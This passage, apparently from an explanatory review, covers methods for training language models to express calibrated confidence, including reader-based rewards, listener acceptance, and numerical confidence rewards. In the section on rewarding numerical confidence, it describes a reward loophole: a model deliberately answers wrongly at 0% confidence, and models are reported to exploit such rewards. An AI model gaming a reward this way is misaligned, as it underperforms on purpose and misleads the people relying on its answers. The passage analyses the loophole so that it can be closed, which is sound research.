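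Band and colleagues call a model calibrated for a particular reader if that reader's forecasts are calibrated. Such a reader can work out in advance how often acting on a forecast will go wrong, and so decide when to say "I don't know" instead.

### From eight drafts to one paragraph

In 2024, Band and colleagues first taught Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023, to state its confidence. They turned 10,000 trivia questions into requests for a paragraph, and Llama wrote eight paragraphs for each. Claude 2 then summarised each set of eight in one paragraph, with confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared. If seven paragraphs dated a canal's opening to 1869 and one to 1859, the summary might read, "I'm about 88% confident that the canal opened in 1869, though 1859 is possible." Fine-tuning on these summaries taught Llama to write such a paragraph in one attempt.

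The researchers then used reinforcement learning on another 40,000 questions. Asking people for forecasts at every step would have been too slow, so they built a surrogate reader from two small models. One lists the answers a paragraph offers, and the other gives each answer a probability. They trained both on Claude 2's readings of paragraphs on 20,000 questions. Because the surrogate rates each answer separately, its probabilities may not add up to 1, so they subtracted five times the shortfall or excess from the reward.

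Under this formula, a hedge can raise the reward only if the text also names an alternative. Suppose the paragraph gives 1869 a 70% chance and mentions no other year. If 1869 is right, the reward is log 0.7 minus a penalty of 1.5, or −1.86. If it is wrong, the reader has given the right answer no probability, so the reward is the minimum log score of −9.2 minus the same 1.5, or −10.7. A plain "1869", read as certain, gets 0 if right and −9.2 if wrong, so it scores better in both cases, even if the reader understands the hedge perfectly. To benefit from hedging, the model therefore has to learn to write "1869, or possibly 1859".

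### Tests with simulated and human readers

The researchers compared the model with a version of Llama 2 7B they had trained by reinforcement learning to give correct answers but not to state its confidence. Claude 2 served as the reader in most tests. The table shows the calibration error of the readers' forecasts.

| Test | Trained for correctness only | After learning from summaries | After reinforcement learning |
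|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, simulated reader (11,313 questions) | 0.367 | 0.166 | 0.108 |
| Trivia, human readers (1,008 questions) | 0.404 | 0.163 | 0.116 |
| School and college science (13,679 questions) | 0.439 | 0.313 | 0.213 |
| Biomedical questions (1,515) | 0.620 | 0.389 | 0.342 |
| Biographies (500 people) | 0.601 | 0.301 | 0.266 |

On the trivia questions, accuracy with human readers was nearly the same for the version trained only for correctness (59.6%) and the final model (60.1%). GPT-4, when asked to state its uncertainty as probabilities, was far more accurate (77.7%), but its calibration error with the simulated reader was 0.212.

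Much of the improvement came from stating any confidence. The simulated tests count a plain answer as 100% confident, so the first column nearly equals the share of wrong answers. The human readers evidently treated plain answers the same way, since 40.4% of those answers were wrong and the calibration error was 0.404. Learning from summaries accounts for most of the drop in calibration error, and the forecast-based reward accounts for the rest.

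The human test provides little evidence about readers who interpret the same wording differently. Band and colleagues sent a sample question to 117 workers, kept the 32 who gave the expected response, and chose the best 15 after an hour-long test built from unambiguous examples. They later removed five whose agreement with Claude had fallen sharply. They told readers to take the text literally and ignore what they already knew. The ten who remained were therefore unusually likely to interpret the text the same way. Many of the model's confidence statements were also percentages, which leave less room for differing interpretations than hedging words do.

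A small share of the texts had more than one reader. On those texts, different readers' confidence ratings had a correlation of 0.89 for the final model and 0.72 for the version trained only on summaries. Reinforcement learning may have pushed the model towards wording that people interpret similarly, though the sample is too small to be sure. In the biography test, which had no human readers, Claude converted hedges to numbers with the help of a fixed table that put "likely" at 75% and "possible" at 30%. The survey averages for "possible" are higher than that.

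### A listener who accepts or rejects

In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) also trained models on a listener's reaction, but their listener only accepts or rejects an answer. A speaker model wrote ten responses to each of 10,000 trivia questions. The researchers blanked out the answer itself in each response so that the listener, Mistral 7B, had to judge by the wording. They counted a response as accepted if the listener's probability of accepting it was above 0.66.

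The preference pairs for DPO then ranked answers in a fixed order. Right answers that the listener accepted and wrong answers that it rejected tied for best, followed by right answers it rejected and then wrong answers it accepted. This ranking lets the model learn from tone and detail as well as hedges. After training, the model added more detail when it was right, and it backed one answer about Pearl Harbor with "Duh."

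Five people then judged answers to questions they couldn't answer themselves. They accepted 32 wrong answers from the untrained model and 17 from the trained one, but almost the same number of right answers (31 and 30). Some of the improvement probably comes from the trained model declining to answer, which it did about 25% of the time on a larger test set, compared with under 1% before training. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also warn that people may find the trained model's confident answers annoying, which a reward based on acceptance would not measure.

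A single threshold also discards information, because a response that the listener accepts at 0.67 counts the same as one it accepts at 0.99. Training therefore does not teach the model to distinguish the two for a user who acts only on near-certainty.

### When the reader changes

Both methods train the model for one reader. Suppose that reader takes "likely" to mean 80%, and the model has learned to use the word for claims that are right 80% of the time. It then writes "likely 1869, otherwise 1859" for someone who takes "likely" to mean 60%. Suppose also that either reader loses 1 point for acting on a wrong answer and 0.3 for saying "I don't know", so acting makes sense only when the reader's confidence is above 70%.

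| | Takes "likely" as 80% | Takes "likely" as 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Average log reward | −0.500 | −0.592 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.20 |
| Decision | Acts | Says "I don't know" |
| Average cost | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The second reader pays half as much again for a word that the model used exactly as it was trained to.

The opposite mismatch leads to overreliance. If the model had learned from the 60% reader, it would use "likely" for claims that are right 60% of the time. The 80% reader would act on these claims, with an average loss of 0.4, compared with 0.3 if the model had said "I don't know." Training on a single reader can't protect both people, and testing with that same reader would show a calibration error of zero whichever reader was chosen.

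### Training on many readers

A developer could instead draw a different reader for each training example and average the rewards. Suppose half the readers take "likely" to mean 60% and the other half take it to mean 80%, and compare the word with "70%", which we assume for now everyone takes to mean 70%.

| Wording | Average log reward if the claim is right | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Likely" | −0.367 | −1.263 |
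| "70%" | −0.357 | −1.204 |

Writing "70%" gets a higher reward than writing "likely", whether the claim is right or wrong, because readers take "likely" to mean different probabilities, as in the earlier calculation with squared error. A model trained this way would therefore replace "likely" with "70%" wherever it could.

Collecting forecasts from many people isn't enough to get this effect. The part of Band's surrogate that assigns probabilities is trained with cross-entropy, a loss that pushes a model's output toward the average of its training values. Given readings of 60% and 80% for the same text, it would learn 70%, and "likely" would get the same reward as "70%". The surrogate would have to distinguish between readers, for example by taking a reader's identity as an input. Another option is to draw each reading from a curve like those in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*,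 provided the curve came from people rather than language models.

The cost of human readings looks manageable. Band and colleagues paid 85 cents per task, so one reading for each of 20,000 training texts would cost about $17,000. Readers' mistakes are a bigger worry because the log reward penalizes extreme readings so heavily. If one reader in 20 misread "highly unlikely" as "highly likely", those misreadings could strongly affect what the model learned about the phrase. Squared error would limit this effect because the penalty for any single reading is at most 1.

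### Rewarding numerical confidence

Since then, most researchers who have trained models for calibration have had the model state its confidence as a number instead of using hedging words. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) trains Llama 3 8B to give an answer and then a whole number from 0 to 10 for its confidence. The reward is the logarithm of the stated confidence if the answer is right, and of one minus the confidence if it is wrong. On trivia questions, calibration error fell from 0.346 to 0.023 and AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86. In the same comparison, the two corrections by Leng and colleagues left the error at 0.33 and 0.36. The improvement in calibration carried over to medical questions, where the error fell from 0.45 to 0.11, but not to questions about everyday knowledge.

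Bani-Harouni and colleagues fixed each answer before training the confidence. If training can change the answer too, the same reward has a loophole. A model can give an answer it knows is wrong, state 0% confidence and be perfectly calibrated. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, closed the loophole with a method they call RLCR:

reward = (1 if right, 0 if wrong) − (confidence − the same 1 or 0)²

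The squared term is the Brier score, another proper scoring rule. The table shows the average reward a model gets for giving its best answer with honest confidence. A deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence gets 0 under all three rewards.

| Chance that the best answer is right | Brier score alone | Correctness plus log score | Correctness plus Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.21 | −0.31 | 0.09 |
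| 50% | −0.25 | −0.19 | 0.25 |
| 70% | −0.21 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.57 | 0.81 |

With the Brier score alone, a deliberately wrong answer always scores at least as well as a real attempt. With the log score plus a point for correctness, it scores better whenever the model's best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. Only the last column is positive throughout, because its average is the square of that chance. Band's reward also uses a logarithm but avoids this problem, because it depends on the probability given to the right answer rather than on the model's confidence in its own answer.

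Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on questions that require combining facts from several passages. Their model had a calibration error of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model trained only for correctness, and its accuracy was nearly the same (62.1% and 63.0%). On six other question sets, the calibration errors were 0.21 and 0.46. Before training, Qwen2.5 7B had an error of 0.40 on those sets, so training only for correctness made calibration worse.

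Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, worked out which rewards are safe in general and showed that models exploit the unsafe ones on ordinary question sets. If a developer doubles the weight on the Brier score relative to the reward's other term, a model again scores higher by deliberately answering wrongly whenever its best answer has less than a 50% chance of being correct. Tan and colleagues also designed safe rewards that punish slight overconfidence more than slight underconfidence, or the reverse. These could make a model more cautious for all readers, but they can't help two readers who need corrections in opposite directions.

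Other papers extend the approach to more of the text. *LoVeC* (2025) trains models to attach a score to each sentence of a long answer, and *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the model's stated confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer.

Readers don't always take an AI's percentages at face value either, as Li and Steyvers's game showed. Ulmer and colleagues add that speakers often round, that an exact figure can suggest more precision than a model has, and that people who struggle with numbers may misunderstand it. Most of the 53 publications they reviewed on verbalized uncertainty used only numbers.

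### Choosing words for each user

Training a model's confidence score separately leaves the choice of hedging words for later. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to match a model's score for each sentence to how consistently the model makes the same claim when asked repeatedly. Another model then rewrites the answer with suitable hedges. The steps are separate partly because reinforcement learning tends to settle on a few outputs, and the usual calibration measures don't penalise a model for repeating one hedge.

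The rewriting can take account of a user's preferred style and the expected audience without new training. But Liu and colleagues choose the hedges from average human readings, so a given score produces the same word for someone who reads "likely" as 60% and someone who reads it as 80%. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* has the same limit because it uses a table of average readings. Its LLM judge also scores hedges using that table, so the test can't detect readers whose interpretations differ from it.

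| Method | What the model learns to state | Reader assumed in training | Tests with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Band and colleagues | Mostly percentages, some hedges | An imitation of Claude 2 | Forecasts from ten screened workers |
| LACIE | Hedges, tone and percentages | Mistral 7B with one threshold | Five workers accepted or rejected answers |
| Rewarding Doubt | A number from 0 to 10 | None | None |
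| RLCR | A number from 0 to 1 | None | None |
| Liu and colleagues | A score per sentence, which another model turns into hedges | An average reader, for the hedges | People judged how natural and suitable the hedges were |

In the last of these tests, people preferred the rewritten text to the strongest alternative 96% of the time on average. The test measured whether they liked the hedges, but not what probability they inferred from them. None of the five methods appears to have been tested on people chosen because they read hedges differently.

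Band and colleagues leave tailoring the wording to different groups of users for future work. Researchers could extend their method to individuals by telling the model in its prompt how a reader interprets a few common hedging phrases, then rewarding it according to that reader's forecasts. To express 80% confidence in a claim, the model would learn to write "likely" to one person and perhaps "very likely" to another. This would require collecting those interpretations from each user, and an answer written for one person could mislead anyone they forwarded it to.

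A test of this would have to report calibration for each reader separately, because errors in opposite directions can cancel when researchers pool the forecasts. The test needn't be large, because if each reader made 100 forecasts on claims that are right about 80% of the time, the measured accuracy would typically be within 4 points of the true figure, close enough to reveal a reader who is off by 20 points.
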